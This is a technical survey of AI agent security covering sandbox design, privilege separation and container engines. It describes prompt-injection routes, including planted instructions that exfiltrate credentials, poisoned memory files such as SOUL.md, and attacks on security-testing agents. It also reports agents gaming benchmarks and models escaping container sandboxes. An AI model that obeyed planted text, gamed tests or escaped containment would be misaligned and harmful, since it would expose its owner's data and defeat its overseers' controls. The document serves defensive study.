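All four agents check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. When someone sends an assistant a document to summarise, one program, under one account, reads the message, passes it to the model, receives a request to open a file, checks the path and opens it. A bug in any of the code that handles the message could expose every file the program can open. A command that the agent runs may also be able to remove the check by changing the program or its settings. In the tests, attackers could rewrite OpenClaw's own code.

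Operating systems avoid this through privilege separation, which divides a program into parts with different permissions. An agent runtime could be split into two programs under separate accounts. The larger one would read messages, call the model and run tools, but have no permission to open the user's files. A much smaller one would have that permission and accept only narrow requests, such as opening a named file for reading, after checking them against rules that the larger program couldn't edit. If a planted instruction then led the agent to request the SSH keys, the small program would reject the request. The small program might also be short enough to pass Anderson's third test. An agent following planted instructions could still misuse any file that the rules allow it to access.

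NVIDIA's experience shows that such a split is easy to lose. According to NVIDIA's earlier guide, *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, OpenClaw's gateway ran inside the sandbox under a different account from the agent, so the agent could not stop the gateway and restart it with altered settings. But OpenShell also sets a kernel flag that stops programs from gaining privileges, which prevented the startup program from switching accounts. NVIDIA's later *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* lists as a known limitation that the gateway and the agent share one account when OpenShell manages the sandbox. OpenShell still enforces its own rules from outside the sandbox, beyond the agent's reach.

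### One context for trusted and untrusted text

The other shared fault is that all four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. The result of every tool call goes into one growing text, and the model reads all of it before choosing the next step. A web page fetched for the weather forecast can therefore influence what the agent does with the owner's mail. Ordinary programs, by contrast, each have their own memory, and when a user chains them, each receives only the output of the one before.

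A runtime can solve part of this problem by keeping a separate conversation store and workspace for each user, which should stop one user from obtaining another's data. Pirch and colleagues found no such deliberate separation in any of the four agents.

The rest is harder because privilege separation requires the kernel to identify which program made a request, and a model's context has no equivalent. The model reads one sequence of text, and its tool calls carry no reliable record of which sentence prompted them. Giving the untrusted text to a second model without permissions helps only partly because, as with a separately sandboxed sub-agent, its report can still contain a planted instruction.

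A runtime can sometimes restrict the second model's report to a format that can't carry an instruction. If the owner wants the total of an electricity bill, for example, the runtime could accept only a single number. A malicious bill could still produce a wrong number, but not a command to forward the owner's mail. This doesn't work for a request to summarise the week's messages, because a summary is free text.

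The researchers compare the problem to data execution prevention, a feature that lets a processor mark areas of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. Language models have no equivalent way to mark text as data, and filters that look for planted instructions can miss some. The researchers recommend labelling each piece of text with its origin, tracking what the agent derives from it, and checking tool calls outside the model. For example, a runtime could require approval for any outgoing message once the agent has read a stranger's web page. This would be a real boundary, but an assistant that reads mail all day would need approval constantly.

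### What NemoClaw's sandbox restricts

NVIDIA released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March 2026. Its sandbox encloses the whole agent, including OpenClaw's gateway, whereas OpenClaw's optional container covers only the tools.

According to the earlier guide, the agent can write to its own folder and a temporary folder, while system folders are read-only. It runs under an ordinary account, can start at most 512 processes and has no compiler. Landlock enforces the file rules, but if the kernel is too old to support it, NemoClaw skips this step without a warning and relies on the container's mounts. On some systems, an owner can share host folders with the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Understand Sandbox State* warns that every process inside can then read everything in those folders, though none can change it.

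The network rules are stricter than those of the coding agents described earlier. OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection that its policy doesn't list and asks the operator whether to allow it. A rule can limit a connection to one program. OpenShell gets the program's identity from the kernel and checks a fingerprint of its file, so another program can't get access just by using the same name. Rules can also allow reading from a site but forbid uploads. For most model providers, OpenShell adds the API key to each request outside the sandbox, so the agent never holds it.

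NVIDIA warns that data could leak through any address this design permits. The default setup allows access to four package registries. For one of them, the JavaScript registry npm, OpenShell checks the destination and the program but not the contents. Claude Code's proxy doesn't check the contents by default either.

### Data that left through permitted connections

*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) demonstrated the problem in April. Pearl works for Lasso, which sells security for AI systems. In two tests, a user asked the agent to start an ordinary project, and the agent installed a malicious package. In the first, the package's code sent out OpenClaw's settings file, which held credentials, through a connection to GitHub. OpenClaw recognised the code as malicious only afterwards. In the second, the code repeatedly sent out the sandbox's command history through the chat service Discord.

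OpenShell enforced its rules correctly, and nothing broke out of the sandbox. The theft was still possible because the rules specify which program may contact which address, and an attacker can use the same program and address as the owner. Files also left Anthropic's Claude Cowork through a permitted address.

Pearl had changed the set-up in four ways before testing, and both routes depended on these changes. The first needed GitHub's command-line program, which Pearl installed by hand, and the second needed a correction to the Discord rule. Pearl argues that an ordinary user would make the same changes, and that later versions of NemoClaw include three of the four. Pearl also allowed direct connections to OpenAI to use a personal key, which is harder to defend because NVIDIA's current documentation lists that step as a common mistake that bypasses the protection for keys. Without it, an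 attacker could have stolen less, but the conversations and project files would still have been exposed.

NVIDIA replied that the tests fell outside its programme for reporting flaws, because "NemoClaw uses OpenShell specifically for scenarios like the one described". Pearl disagrees because the sandbox didn't limit the harm in these cases. Each has a point. The host's files stayed safe, which they wouldn't have with OpenClaw's defaults, but an assistant's most valuable data is often inside the sandbox.

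NVIDIA does fix flaws in the boundary itself. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24222* reports that versions before 0.0.18 failed to keep some of the host's environment variables out of the sandbox, so planted text could make the agent leak them. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed 18 flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell in August 2026. Two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9 out of 10. One allowed an escape from the sandbox, and the other let dangerous inputs through when creating a sandbox, much like OpenClaw's container flaw.

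From version 0.0.133, NVIDIA keeps the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other providers on the host in new installations, which leaves fewer credentials for an attacker to find. Pearl wants a further check on every outgoing connection. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn't stop data exfiltration* explains that the sandbox would first block data derived from credential files. In doubtful cases, a second model would then judge whether the outgoing data fits the user's request. The first step is close to the tracking that Pirch and colleagues recommend. The second has the usual weakness of using a model as a guard, which is that the attacker chooses the text it judges.

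### Memory files that outlast the attack

In Pearl's second test, the malicious package also changed SOUL.md, the file that describes the assistant's character and manner. OpenClaw reads this file at the start of every session, along with MEMORY.md, which holds what the assistant has learned. An instruction planted there no longer depends on the package or web page it came from, so it still loads after the user deletes the package. Li and colleagues found the same attack route in coding agents.

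Restarting doesn't help, because NVIDIA stores these files separately from the container so that the assistant keeps its memory. Rebuilds and upgrades copy the agent's whole home folder into the new sandbox, so an owner who upgrades to fix a flaw also copies any instruction an attacker has already planted. Only destroying the sandbox removes the instruction, and restoring the memory files from a backup could bring it back.

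An attacker may be able to affect an agent's memory without editing a file. When a conversation grows too long, the agent condenses it and may save parts to memory. Pirch and colleagues warn that this step can turn a planted sentence or a tool's mistake into a lasting record.

NemoClaw once had an optional lock, called Shields, that made the memory, skills and workspace folders read-only to the agent, according to NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*. It was off by default, and NVIDIA removed it in version 0.0.120. The company now says nobody should treat the agent's editable settings as a boundary. It advises watching them for changes and rebuilding the sandbox from trusted material after a suspected attack.

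According to NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026), NemoClaw searches what the agent writes to memory for 14 patterns typical of passwords and keys, so it doesn't catch instructions in plain English. The check also covers only writes made with the agent's file tools. A shell command can write to the same file unchecked, as with the workspace check in Gemini CLI.

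A permanent lock would take away a feature users want. Pearl told TechTalks that asking an agent to update its own character is a core feature, and that moving such edits to a separate program would make the assistant safer but clumsier. A reasonable compromise would treat the files differently. Since SOUL.md changes rarely, an owner could approve each edit from outside the sandbox. For MEMORY.md, which changes all the time, the runtime could at least record where each entry came from, as Pirch and colleagues suggest, so that the owner can remove everything from a bad source.

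### Insecure by design, and what to do about the rest

Pirch and colleagues write that some abilities of agents "remain insecure by design", but they don't list them. The clearest candidate is the shared context, since no one has a reliable way to make a model treat part of its input purely as data.

The researchers think many of the other weaknesses can be fixed with methods that operating systems already use. Sandboxing and filters on outgoing traffic can be added to these agents now, provided that the filters cover mail, chat, web tools and shell commands. Other methods need adapting. Skills should declare the permissions they need, so that a weather skill can't open private mail. The runtime should keep its list of tools fixed so that a skill can't replace a trusted one and, as Li and colleagues also propose, keep a log that the agent can't alter. The researchers also want safe defaults,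 because few users understand the settings well enough to choose stricter ones. Making the core smaller, as Nanobot does, helps only if the parts moved out of it have fewer permissions than before.

They add that combining the protections already in use would improve security without new research. Judging roughly from their results, an agent that combined them might block ten of the 16 attacks, since at least one of the four agents blocked each of those ten. That assumes the protections work together, which they may not, since one kernel flag in NemoClaw disabled the separation of accounts. Four of the remaining six attacks failed only where an agent lacked the feature under attack. The last two, taking another user's data and messaging outsiders, worked on every agent, but separate storage for each user and a list of permitted recipients would be fairly simple remedies.

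## Security-testing agents whose containers could control the host

Companies pay security testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. Agents now do some of this work. They scan the target's network, read its web pages, open its files and try known attacks, usually from a container on the tester's machine. Whoever controls the target also controls most of what the agent reads, so these agents routinely encounter hostile text.

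### Twelve agents and a hostile target

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined twelve open-source security-testing agents. They chose the most popular ones that run without supervision and that their makers advertise for testing a system from outside, without its source code. In June 2026 these ranged from DarkMoon, with 379 GitHub stars, to STRIX, with almost 26,000. The researchers work for Cracken, which sells AI-driven security testing, so they were examining rivals, but the settings they criticise are in public code that anyone can check.

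The assumed attacker controls only the target and knows nothing in advance about the tester or the agent. The researchers kept each agent's default configuration but turned on any optional sandbox or safety rules. They also assumed that testers had changed default passwords and reset the worker container, where the agent's commands run, after every job, so testers who skip these precautions would be at greater risk.

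A deceptive target could get an agent to run the attacker's code almost every time, even with models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Once that code ran, the tester's protection depended on the container and its settings.

| Agent | Setting | What the setting exposed |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | Privileged mode and host networking | The whole host, with root's powers |
| AIRecon | Host networking | Services on the host, including the agent runtime, which required no password and could run code there |
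| PentAGI | Docker socket in the main agent container, on in the example settings | The whole host, through the Docker service |
| DarkMoon | Docker socket in the worker container | The whole host, through the Docker service |
| PentestAgent | Writable folder from the user's home directory | The user's account, because the program on the host acts on settings stored in that folder |

Three more agents, METATRON, nebula and xalgorix, have no operating-system sandbox, so their commands run directly on the tester's computer. PentestGPT shared a folder of live program code with its worker, and RedAmon gave an attacker access to the host's network but not full control of the host.

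Ten of the twelve agents gave an attacker at least some control over the host. The paper gives two counts for full control, eight in its text and nine in its results. None of the container escapes the researchers describe needed a kernel flaw. They found no reliable way to escape the STRIX and Artemis containers, though one may exist. STRIX and AIRecon both let the agent's tools craft packets and change network settings, but only AIRecon put its container on the host's network.

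Eleven of the agents also exposed API keys or records of earlier jobs. These records can include a client's passwords and unfixed security weaknesses. The worker doesn't need any of this, but many of the agents ran the agent runtime and the commands in the same container. RedAmon used separate containers but shared one internal key between them, which gave access to every user's stored conversations.

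Ten out of twelve isn't an estimate of how often other kinds of agent, such as coding agents or personal assistants, run with such settings. The researchers chose the projects by popularity among security-testing tools, which need unusual network permissions and deliberately interact with hostile systems. Many of the projects are also small. The figures do show that security professionals ship these settings too.

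### What the settings were for

Developers had practical reasons for most of these permissions. Many security tools work at a low level of the network. For instance, a scanner can guess a remote machine's operating system by sending it unusual packets and studying the replies, which requires particular Linux capabilities and usually root inside the container. Developers tend to grant these powers to the whole worker, or to turn on privileged mode so that every tool works. Either way, every command the agent runs has these powers.

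Pasquini and colleagues would put the scanner in its own container, with only the capabilities it needs. The agent could not run commands there, only request a scan by giving a target and a few ordinary options. The interface would leave out the option that makes the scanner run scripts. A proxy outside the containers would limit all traffic to approved targets. An ordinary proxy can't relay specially built packets, though, so this container would probably need a firewall that filters by destination address instead.

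Scanning rarely requires host networking, because a container on its own network can reach remote targets. The container may need a more direct connection to test the local network, but Docker can give it a separate address there without sharing the host's.

Limits on actual traffic would also fix a common weakness in the agents' safety rules. Seven of the twelve agents had such rules, and an attacker could bypass all seven. RedAmon, for example, forbids its agent to contact about 150 sensitive sites, including government and financial ones. The rule applies only to the model's requests, not to the worker's connections, so an attacker who controls the worker could use the tester's machine to attack those sites. The workspace check in Gemini CLI's file tool had the same gap.

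These agents also need to keep state, because a worker container is disposable and a job may last for days. PentestAgent's shared folder let data outlast the container, but it also held settings that the program on the host uses. RedAmon gave its worker write access to the source code of its own MCP servers, so a change made during one client's job would still be there during the next client's, even if the tester had rebuilt the container.

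Keeping results apart from code and settings is safer. The agent can store its working data in a Docker volume, a storage area that Docker manages, as long as no program on the host treats the contents as instructions. Code and settings can be read-only. For reports and other files that a person needs, Pasquini and colleagues suggest one narrow tool that copies a named file from the worker into an isolated folder, where someone can inspect it before opening it. They also suggest sharing as little of the agent's memory as possible between jobs, because it changes too often for a person to approve each entry.

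Agents that start other containers can do so through the Docker socket. PentAGI picks a suitable image (the packaged files from which Docker starts a container) for each task. Its documentation, vxcontrol's *PentAGI*, advertises "complete isolation" but also says that the main service runs as root because it needs the socket. For production or sensitive work, the documentation strongly recommends running the worker containers on a second server. This is sound advice because an attacker who takes over that server still has to get from there to the tester's main system.

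According to the same documentation, the service can run without root if it reaches Docker over a network connection instead of the socket. This reduces the permissions of PentAGI's own process, but Docker will still carry out the same commands. Docker warns that containers can reach such a network address even when a firewall shields it from other machines, and requires encryption and certificates for the connection. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) recorded a medium-severity sandbox flaw in the part of PentAGI that communicates with Docker. The fix was still awaiting acceptance in mid-July.

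Docker's rootless mode runs the Docker service under an ordinary account, so an attacker who controls the service gets that account's access instead of root's. The service should therefore have its own account, separate from the user's. A private Docker service inside a virtual machine offers stronger separation.

### A build service in place of the socket

Agents often need only one or two of Docker's many functions. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests such a case. A language model interviews a simulated business customer, writes an agent to meet the customer's needs and runs it as a working service. The model has to build an image and start a container, which is the usual reason for mounting the Docker socket.

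The test instead uses a small service on the host with four functions: report that it is running, deploy the agent's program, report on the deployment, and accept the finished work. The model writes its program and a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building an image, in a shared folder. It then calls the deploy function, and the service builds the image and starts the container. The model's deploy tool takes no arguments, so the model cannot request a host folder, privileged mode or the host's network through it. The new container has no host folders mounted.

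Srivastava and colleagues chose this design partly because a model with access to the socket would also have controlled every other container in the test. Some of those containers hold material the model isn't supposed to see, such as the simulated customer's private documents.

The same approach would suit the developer whose tests need a temporary database. A service with three functions could start the database, report its status and remove it, so the agent would not need the socket. Someone would have to write and review another function for each new need, which is inconvenient when an agent's needs change daily and is probably one reason developers mount the socket.

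The build service still has Docker's full power behind it, so its own checks have to hold:

- It must know who is calling. AIRecon's agent runtime accepted requests from anything that could connect, and so did the RedAmon service that starts containers.
- It must treat the Dockerfile as a stranger's program. The commands in it run during the build, before the finished container exists. The build therefore needs the same restrictions as the container, with limits on time, memory, disk space and network access.
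- It must read files only from the agent's folder and check where each path really leads. A symbolic link could otherwise bring a private file from the host into the image, much as links defeated OpenClaw's folder check.
- It must choose the container's mounts, network and privileges itself. RedAmon's service took the name of the image to run from settings that a caller could supply. OpenClaw made a similar mistake when it copied a list of folders to Docker unchecked.
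- It should keep credentials out of the container it starts. In AppSci-Bench, that container receives the keys for a model service as environment variables. A proxy could add them to each request instead, as OpenShell does.

Docker gives the same advice in general terms, asking for extra care with parameters when a program creates containers for other people. Srivastava and colleagues mention deployment checks, but these keep the test's results valid. They reject a program that doesn't accept the expected input or whose source has changed since the last deployment.

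When the model finishes, the test stops the model's container before starting the one with the evaluation data. Otherwise, a background process left running could reach that data at an address it already knew. A build service also needs to stop old containers, because the agent's code would otherwise keep running after the task has ended.

Replacing the socket with four functions reduces what an attacker can request, but the containers still share the host's kernel. The main improvement is on Anderson's third test, because a person can review four functions far more thoroughly than everything the Docker service accepts.

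### Five rules for a container

Excessive permissions also occur outside security testing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for ways to score well on ten popular tests of AI agents without doing the work. In one, AgentBench, the container for database questions ran as root with the Docker socket mounted. It needed neither, because the task only compares an agent's answers with the correct ones and never starts a container. A separate flaw let an agent run code in that container, and the socket then gave it a path to the host.

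Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, an agent that searches such tests for flaws, and wrote a checklist for people who design them. Five of its rules concern the sandbox:

- Grant only the capabilities that the task requires, and don't run as root by default.
- Never mount the Docker socket, other control sockets of the host, or privileged device files.
- Allow outgoing connections only to the hosts that the task needs, or to none.
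- Mount host folders read-only where possible, and allow writing only in a dedicated working folder.
- Review permissions for each task, and don't apply one permissive default to all of them.

The second rule alone would have removed the exposed sockets in PentAGI and DarkMoon. The fourth covers PentestAgent, as long as the working folder holds no settings or code that the host will use later. None of the rules mentions host networking, which AIRecon uses, so they cover it only if a reader counts it as a capability. A sixth rule against it would be worth adding.

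The advice about root is less settled. Pasquini and colleagues think it mostly doesn't matter whether the worker runs as root, unless the container has another bad setting. However, they found such settings in most of the agents they tested, and a writable host folder is more dangerous when root in the container is also root on the host. Running the worker as an ordinary user has few drawbacks where the tools allow it.

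BenchJack's own container starts with every Linux capability removed and mounts one folder, which contains the test under examination. It needs so little access because it reads code and runs programs but doesn't have to scan a network.

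## Five sandbox products measured on one machine

Even a container as tightly restricted as BenchJack's shares the host's kernel. If the kernel has a flaw that code in the container can trigger, the container's restrictions may not help. Some sandbox products therefore put another layer between the code and the host. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on one server. The products' engines, the software that starts the code and isolates it, fall into three classes: ordinary containers, user-space kernels and microVMs.

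### One file request through three engines

Suppose an agent writes a Python script that opens data.csv in its workspace. Python makes a system call to open the file, and the engine determines which kernel receives the call.

Docker creates ordinary containers with a program called runc, which sets up the namespaces and limits before the script starts. The script then makes its requests directly to the host's kernel, including the request to open data.csv. If there is a seccomp filter, it checks whether the script may make this kind of call. The kernel then looks up data.csv in the container's file tree, compares the file's permissions with the script's account and opens the file.

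gVisor, Google's user-space kernel, puts a program called the Sentry between the script and the host. The Sentry receives the system call and handles it much as a kernel would, with its own file tree and permission checks. When it needs something from the host, such as the contents of the file, it makes a system call of its own, and a seccomp filter restricts it to a short list of calls. An attacker would usually have to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those few calls can reach.

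A microVM has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate the microVM from the host. The guest kernel looks up data.csv on a virtual disk and opens it. If the contents aren't in memory yet, the kernel requests them from the virtual disk. A host program called the virtual machine monitor, such as Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or libkrun, then typically reads them from a large file that serves as the disk.

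A microVM still depends on the host's kernel. On Linux, these monitors rely on KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, and the host also carries the machine's network traffic. An attacker who controls the guest kernel therefore needs a flaw in the monitor, in KVM or in the host's other code that serves the virtual machine to reach the host. Firecracker includes a companion program, the jailer, that restricts the monitor in case someone takes it over. According to the Amazon Web Services bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), the jailer had a flaw that could cause files on the host to be overwritten.

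*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest AI hosting companies typically use either Firecracker, whose design its developers described in a 2020 paper (Agache and colleagues), or gVisor, whose performance Young and colleagues studied in 2019. Much of the open-source software for agents uses ordinary Docker containers instead, because they are fast and compatible with existing programs.

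Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded how many kinds of system call each engine sent to the host's kernel. They ran a trivial command and a Python program that loads data-analysis libraries, each a hundred times. During the Python program, the container used 62 kinds of call, gVisor 41 and Firecracker 13. Firecracker used the same 13 for the trivial command, because the Python program's extra work took place in the guest kernel.

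### Five products with default settings

The server was a physical machine running Ubuntu, and the researchers left every product at its default settings. They compared six properties: access to the host's kernel, leaks of information about the host, room for extra protections, published flaws, speed of updates, and public testing for new flaws. They gave no overall score because an operator who fears a breakout needs a different product from one who mainly wants prompt updates.

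| Product | Engine | Calls the engine's filter allows | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details revealed, of 28 checks | Protections an operator can't add, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor (user-space kernel) | 84 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 55 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | No filter | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| daytona | runc (container) | No filter | 11 | 10 | 5 |
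| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, number not established | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The filter limits which system calls an attacker could make to the host's kernel after taking over the engine. For comparison, Docker's standard filter always allows 361 calls. A tight filter doesn't prevent the takeover. Firecracker had the tightest filter in the group, and it still had two published flaws in early 2026 that crossed the boundary with the host.

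Daytona has no filter because it starts every container in privileged mode. Privileged mode also blocks four protections that an operator might want to add, and a separate omission blocks a fifth, a limit on the number of processes. Runc accepts all five. Daytona's results are therefore worse than an ordinary Docker container's would be, and they reflect Daytona's settings more than the security of containers in general.

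Some of Daytona's leaks, including the host's kernel version, come from sharing the host's kernel. Code inside the sandbox could also read the serial numbers of the server's disks, which identify the machine as long as the disks stay in it. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware model because the Sentry doesn't yet substitute its own values for these. Arrakis revealed the processor's name through a default that an operator can change.

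The column on extra protections is the least certain, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov mostly worked out from source code whether an operator could add a protection and didn't check that the product would still run with it added.

### Reachable features and exploitable ones

The 14 risky features are parts of the Linux kernel linked to past attacks: nine system calls, three devices and two system files. A test program tried to use each one from inside the sandbox. A feature counted as reachable if the request arrived at the code that handles it. To exploit a reachable feature, an attacker would also need an unpatched flaw in that code and a way past any other limits.

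The count also doesn't reflect which kernel receives the request, so it is a poor way to compare a microVM with a container. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but in Daytona those are features of the host's kernel, while a program in microsandbox mostly reaches the guest kernel. A flaw in the guest kernel would at first give an attacker control only of the virtual machine, and the attacker would still have to get past the monitor or KVM.

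It also isn't entirely clear what the count measures for microVMs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute e2b's low count to Firecracker's 55-call filter, but that filter restricts Firecracker's own process on the host, and the test program ran inside the virtual machine. It seems more likely that the guest kernel had fewer features or that the test program ran under an account with fewer privileges. gVisor's score of 5 is easier to interpret. The Sentry handles the calls itself and doesn't implement some of the risky ones, so software that needs those calls fails.

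Arrakis comes last because its default virtual machine lets ordinary programs open the KVM device, which they could use to start another virtual machine inside the first (nested virtualisation). The researchers sent the device three harmless queries, and the replies matched those of a working KVM that could run a virtual machine with up to six processors. They did not try to create one, and they didn't know whether the makers of arrakis had enabled the feature on purpose. Without it, arrakis would score 11, the same as microsandbox and Daytona.

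The one-point difference comes from nested virtualisation, which turned out to matter. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes a KVM flaw, disclosed in summer 2026, that let code in a virtual machine take over the host. Few people had reviewed the faulty code since 2010 because most virtual machines never run it, but nested virtualisation does. An arrakis server with an unpatched kernel was therefore probably exposed, while a microVM without nested virtualisation would usually have been safe, even before the flaw was reported.

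### Old engines in new products

The Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc projects normally publish a security fix on the same day they disclose the flaw. How soon an operator gets the fix depends on the product built around these engines.

| Product | Engine version in May 2026 | Published security fixes it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Current | None |
| daytona | Current, supplied with Docker | None |
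| microsandbox | Updated every one to three months | None exist |
| e2b, self-hosted | Unchanged for 399 days | At least one, for 44 days or more |
| arrakis | Unchanged for at least 471 days | Two, for 90 and 7 days or more |

Arrakis's engine was 471 days old, but Arrakis had been missing a published security fix for 90 days, which is still long for a flaw that scored 9.1 out of 10. Cloud Hypervisor had made 12 releases in the meantime. Arrakis missed them because its installer specifies a fixed version that nothing updates automatically.

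E2b lacked the fix for a Firecracker flaw that AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) rates important. Someone with root in the virtual machine could crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. The study's finding applies to self-hosted e2b, since the company doesn't publish which version its hosted service uses.

gVisor's fixes often arrive before anyone outside the project knows about the flaw. For four flaws published since 2023, the repaired version had been available for between 165 and 458 days. Operators who update regularly benefit from this, but those who wait for a security notice before updating could be exposed for more than a year without knowing it.

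Counts of published flaws, like OpenClaw's advisories, need careful interpretation. In the two years to May 2026, runc had four flaws, all of them escapes. gVisor had three and no escapes, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each, and libkrun had none. Libkrun's zero is weak evidence of safety, because Andronchik and Lokhmakhov found no public testing or academic study of it. They consider it unmeasured and leave it out of that ranking.

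Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures. Among the five engines, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzzing programs, but its automatic checks only confirmed that they compiled. One of them covered the virtual disk code, where a severe flaw became known in May 2026. A security specialist from another project, Qubes OS, found the flaw, apparently by reading the code. Firecracker had no public fuzzing results, but Amazon may fuzz it privately.

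### What the comparison leaves out

The study assumes that one organisation runs hostile code on its own machines. It excludes hosted services where several customers share a computer, attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing, and attacks on the service that creates and manages the sandboxes. But the agent runtime in AIRecon, which accepted commands from anyone, and OpenClaw's gateway are both services that create and manage sandboxes.

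For agents, a more important omission is the protection of data inside the sandbox. The category the researchers borrowed from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, assumes that the code has no outgoing network connection, but most coding agents have one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left network rules, secrets handling and each product's default settings for a second part of their work. A product could therefore do well on all six properties and still let an agent upload its owner's email.

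### Whether a shared kernel can still hold untrusted code

Several companies argue that containers no longer protect the host. The AI security company Depthfirst warned that "containers are no longer a security boundary," according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* bases its argument on the kernel's design, in which a container runs through the same kernel code as every other process. Edera sells another way of isolating containers, so it gains if customers accept this argument.

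Their main evidence is the run of Linux kernel flaws in 2026. Depthfirst counted 5,976 published since the start of the year. That number overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers issue a public identifier for almost any fix that might affect security, and many of those fixes are in parts that a given machine never uses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 for the two years to May 2026, and their total grew as the databases caught up.

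Individual flaws are better evidence. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* describes four serious ones that became public within about 14 days in spring 2026. All were variations on one pattern, and each could give an ordinary program root permissions. In a bulletin on a kernel flaw that spring, AWS (2026) listed seven Amazon Linux kernel lines, from 4.14 to 6.18, as affected and promised patched versions of Fargate, its service for running containers, by 25 May.

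A later case shows how slowly fixes can spread. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that Linux developers fixed the flaw on 6 August, but that Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, had not shipped the fix by 23 September. By then Depthfirst had released working attack code, so even an Ubuntu operator who installed every update on the day it appeared would have been exposed.

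AI models can also carry out such attacks themselves. Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built a container benchmark with known weaknesses planted in it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an agent broke out of a standard virtual machine more than once but did not escape Firecracker in the time allowed. In October 2026, iTnews reported that a researcher had gained control of a host from inside a Firecracker microVM through a flaw in the host's Linux kernel. The test ran without Firecracker's jailer.

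The October flaw complicates the advice to replace containers with microVMs. A microVM reduces its code's access to the host's kernel but still uses part of that kernel. Operators who ran their own Firecracker servers had to patch and restart the host, because the flaw could not be fixed from inside the virtual machine. AWS said its own services were unaffected. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the takeover happened only on the researchers' own machines, although Vercel, a web hosting company, confirmed that the researchers had also obtained some of the host's memory on its live systems.

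Others in the dispute think that agents mostly do harm through operations they are allowed to perform, so rules about files and network connections matter more than the engine. Vercel, which sells a sandbox built on Firecracker, takes a version of this view. It argues that code can escape containment through a single network path that the designers overlooked, without crossing the virtual machine boundary, but it still considers both the virtual machine and network boundaries necessary.

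The cases described so far mostly support this argument. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude read a file it was allowed to read and sent it over a connection it was allowed to make. Pearl's tests of NemoClaw moved data out through permitted services. Even the container escapes that Pasquini and colleagues described relied on settings rather than kernel flaws. But researchers chose these cases, often because they were looking for weak settings or weak network rules. No survey of real incidents shows how often agents do harm in each way.

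Companies have commercial reasons to take this side too. Lasso, where Pearl works, and Pillar Security both sell products that monitor agents. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) propose a sandbox that restricts ordinary Linux processes without a container or virtual machine. They object that containers and microVMs need extra privileges, prepared system images and time to start. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies.

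Startup time is now a weak objection to sandboxes. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* gives about 90 milliseconds for Daytona's containers and about 150 for e2b's microVMs. Either delay is negligible for an agent that waits several seconds for a model's reply. Sandboxes still have other drawbacks. For example, a developer who wants an agent to use the tools already installed on a laptop has to copy them into a virtual machine first, and may give up and mount the home folder.

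Red Hat's test suggests that a shared kernel can hold up better than Depthfirst claims. The tester used one of the spring flaws to attack a container on OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform. The attack gave root inside the container almost at once, but further attempts to reach the host failed because other restrictions held. This shows that a kernel flaw does not always give an attacker access to the host, though Red Hat sells OpenShift and a better attacker might have succeeded.

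The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no product to sell, considers container isolation generally too weak to serve as a strong boundary alone, according to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance. It recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

This is good advice for code that might be hostile, which agents increasingly run. According to Clubic, the researchers who discovered the October flaw needed three days and less than $700 in AI model fees, though they guided the work themselves. This weakens the old defence of containers, that few attackers could find and exploit a new kernel flaw and that those who could would save it for a valuable target. When attacks are that cheap, an ordinary developer's laptop can be worth the effort.

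But someone whose agent can read every file in the home folder and contact any address should restrict that access before moving to a microVM. A sentence planted in something the agent reads can exploit this, and it works equally well in a virtual machine with the same folders and connections. Removing the credentials, the Docker socket and the open network connection takes little work and stops the easiest attacks. The choice of engine then matters most where the host holds something the agent must never reach, such as other customers' data.

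The two measures also work together. In a gVisor project post, *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) run OpenClaw and two similar assistants in separate gVisor sandboxes, each with its own set of abilities. The models they use and the chat server that connects them also have their own sandboxes. An attacker who controls one assistant doesn't automatically get the abilities of the others, but the assistants still read one another's messages, so a planted instruction could spread through the chat.

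### Choosing an engine in Kubernetes

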